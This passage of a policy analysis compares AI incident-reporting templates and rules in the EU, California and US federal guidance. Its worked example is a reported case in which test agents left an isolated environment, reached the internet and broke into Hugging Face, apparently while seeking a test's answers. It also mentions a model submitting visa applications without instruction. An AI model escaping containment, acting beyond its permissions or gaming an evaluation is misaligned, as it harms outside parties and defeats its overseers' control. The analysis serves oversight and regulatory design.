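| System | Numbers: database ID, serial or batch number, software version | Context of use, autonomy, and whether several systems interacted | Documents such as model cards and datasheets |
| Cause | Open questions on what went wrong and the likely cause | Fixed choices, such as human error or misuse, with room to explain | Detailed categories |
| People affected | Users | Fixed choices, such as children or businesses | Affected organisations and individuals |
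| Severity of harm | Core types of harm, with an estimate of severity | Core types of harm, with an estimate of severity | The same, plus how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

These differences reflect different purposes. A serial number helps an inspector find a faulty product, while a field for autonomy helps an analyst compare incidents across products. The OECD's fixed choices make causes easier to count, but a reporter filling in the form early on may have to guess. The EU draft's open questions don't force a guess, but they risk the uninformative answers that Sidhu and colleagues warn about.

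None of the OECD's criteria is legally required. CSET designed its components for a mandatory scheme that would also cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues suggest making some items, such as the number of users harmed, optional at first because reporters may not be able to assess them in time.

### First notices and later reports

A deadline of a few days forces a company to report before it understands what happened. The EU's rules for general-purpose models therefore divide the report into stages. The first report covers seven of the nine items, and the company must note anything it does not yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

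Suppose a company discovers a serious cybersecurity breach on 1 March and resolves it on 1 May. Its first report is due by 6 March because cybersecurity breaches have a five-day limit. If it reports that day, updates follow on 3 April and 1 May, and the final report is due by 30 June. In California, if the breach qualified, the company would have until 16 March to file a single report, which it could choose to amend later.

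Staged reports are useful only if the regulator can link them. The EU template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which act legal found surprising. An analyst who counted submissions could therefore count the same breach four times. The analyst could also undercount incidents, because companies may group similar ones in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest.

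Regulators still need to ask questions after receiving a report, because even a long form can get vague answers. In November 2026, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The company's response is already one of the nine items, and a Commission spokesperson had said that reports were "not just a tick-box" and must describe planned measures precisely.

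### Five principles and a sample template

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that combines fixed choices and open text. They base it on five principles:

- **Iterative:** each report is labelled initial, follow-up or final, and an incident number links the series.
- **Pragmatic:** the first report covers only what a reporter can reasonably know, with detailed analysis left for later.
- **Epistemically transparent:** reporters state whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown.
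- **Unambiguous:** precise wording and suggested factors help reporters work out which facts are relevant.
- **Analysable:** software can read the reports, so analysts can add more detailed categories afterwards.

The table fills in the template's main items for the Hugging Face breach as OpenAI might have done in late July, using only facts that later became public. An asterisk in the template appears to mark a compulsory field, although the template has no key to confirm this.

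| Field | Kind of answer | Asterisk | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report type | Fixed choice | Yes | Initial |
| Reporter's role | Fixed choice | Yes | Developer |
| Start date | Date and certainty | Yes | June or July 2026, estimated |
| Detection date | Date and certainty | Yes | By 16 July 2026, estimated |
| End date | Date and certainty | Yes | Unknown |
| What the system did | Open text | No | Agents left a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
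| Model name | Open text | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a separate entry for an unreleased model |
| Model version | Open text | Yes | Not public |
| Intended use | Fixed choice | Yes | Other: internal test of hacking ability |
| Deployment | Open text | No | Autonomous agents with access to a package-fetching service |
| Safeguards | Open text | No | Isolated environment, with filters against cyberattacks turned off |
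| Impacted parties | Open text | Yes | Hugging Face, and possibly its customers and partners |
| Type of harm | Fixed choice | Yes | Other: unauthorised access |
| Economic damage | Number and certainty | No | Unknown |
| Suspected causes | Open text | Yes | Unknown flaw in the package service, and agents seeking the test's answers |
| Suspected causes | Fixed choice | Yes | Model, system and deployment context |

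The last two rows pair a list of suggested causes with an open question. The ticked boxes would let an analyst find other incidents involving the deployment context, and the written answer explains what "deployment context" means in this incident. The list also prompts reporters to consider causes they might have overlooked, such as gaps in company policy.

Two of the fixed lists do not fit the breach. The choices for intended use include medical diagnosis and recruitment but not safety testing, and the types of harm do not include a security breach. The reporter would have to choose "other" for both, so a count of the main categories would not show the event's distinctive features. A later reader could still find them in the text space beside each "other" box.

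The certainty labels keep estimates from looking like established facts, but they apply only to the three dates, the numbers of people affected and the economic damage. Although the third principle covers every answer, a reporter who is unsure of the model version has no box for marking that uncertainty.

The detection date is also unclear. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. A follow-up report might therefore change the detection date by two months. Separate fields for when the developer and the affected party each noticed a problem would avoid this.

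For the end date, Sidhu and colleagues chose the day the system returned to normal. This removes an ambiguity they had found in the EU's version, but it works poorly in the Hugging Face case because "normal" is hard to define for experimental agents. Hugging Face could, however, say when it shut the intruders out.

It seems wrong that the description of what the system did has no asterisk, since a reporter could apparently skip the main narrative but would have to tick a box for intended use. The template also lacks a field for the company's response, which the EU requires in the first report. This field would be easy to add and would cover several of Arnold and Llerena's questions.

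### Control incidents and near misses

The US federal guidance on control incidents from October 2026 fits the Hugging Face breach much better than the state laws do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" by AI agents that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone is harmed.

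The definition explicitly covers development and evaluation. Besides hacking, it includes unauthorised payments, physical movements and contact with outsiders, such as the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted.

The same document defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. Under most other definitions, a near miss is an event that almost caused harm. An agent's escape that does no damage is a near miss under those definitions but a control incident under the federal one. Analysts who combined near misses from both kinds of scheme would be counting different kinds of events together.

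The table applies the definitions to the breach and to three invented variations.

| Event | California | EU, general-purpose models | US federal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor stops the agents before they use the flaw | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Near miss |
| The agents reach the internet but do nothing there | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Control incident |
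| The agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | OpenAI notified the authorities | Control incident |
| The agents disable a hospital's systems and a patient dies | Reportable | Reportable within 10 days | Control incident |

The federal definitions are also vague in places. Two companies could easily disagree about whether an action was "significant", or whether an unwritten expectation amounted to an implicit policy. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so a regulator cannot yet use the document to distinguish a trivial breach of instructions from a dangerous one.

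The document's ten voluntary practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. But California's law offers a way to make such guidance binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if it is intended to address catastrophic risk and its standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards, and if it did, failing to meet them would violate state law. The wider definition would therefore apply only to companies that made this choice.

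### Wider reporting and its costs

Several proposals would lower the threshold for reporting. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier California bill, has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November 2026, state advisers recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the legislature has not yet acted on this.

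A narrow threshold can also make an absence of reports hard to interpret. California's yearly summaries of critical safety incidents begin in January 2027. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, whether serious events fell outside the definition, or whether companies failed to report them. At the August hearing, the committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

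Sidhu and colleagues write that reporting everything can reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but are serious in total. They add that it also takes up companies' and regulators' time, especially if someone has to read every report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

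The regulator's workload depends heavily on how much detail the law requires in each report. Suppose a wider law produced 2,000 near-miss reports a year. If reviewing a full report took 20 hours, the regulator would need 40,000 hours, or 25 people working 1,600 hours each. If the law instead required a short notice that took 15 minutes to read, all 2,000 would take 500 hours. The regulator could then request full reports on the most worrying 100, which would take another 2,000 hours to review. The total would be 2,500 hours, less than two people's work for a year.

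Arnold and Llerena recommend roughly this approach. They would have companies file simple notices for a wide range of incidents and more demanding disclosures for a narrow range. For less urgent events, companies could report periodically instead of interrupting their response to fill in a form. Choosing the 100 cases would be difficult, because analysts at NASA's aviation reporting system could not tell in advance which reports were trivial. A regulator would therefore need to keep the other 1,900 notices and search them again when a new pattern emerged.

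Companies may also have to report one event to several authorities. In the EU, financial firms already report major technology incidents under a separate law. Under the draft guidance for high-risk AI, they would have to file an additional report only if the incident affected fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). This would reduce duplicate reporting, but a count based only on AI Act reports would miss the AI incidents that firms reported only under the other law.

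Widening the definition does not help if the people required to report cannot see the incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers of models with downloadable weights often cannot observe what happens after someone else installs them. New York's law also selects models by the resources used to train them, so it can miss a model that was trained with fewer resources but runs a powerful agent. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents.

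These businesses far outnumber frontier developers, and many have no safety team. Matias and Zhang therefore also call for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Safe harbours might encourage some businesses to report, but a small clinic or shop would also need a form it could complete without knowing the model's architecture. California's portal already accepts confidential reports from the public (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), but the law requires officials to review only developers' reports, so a clinic's report could go unread.
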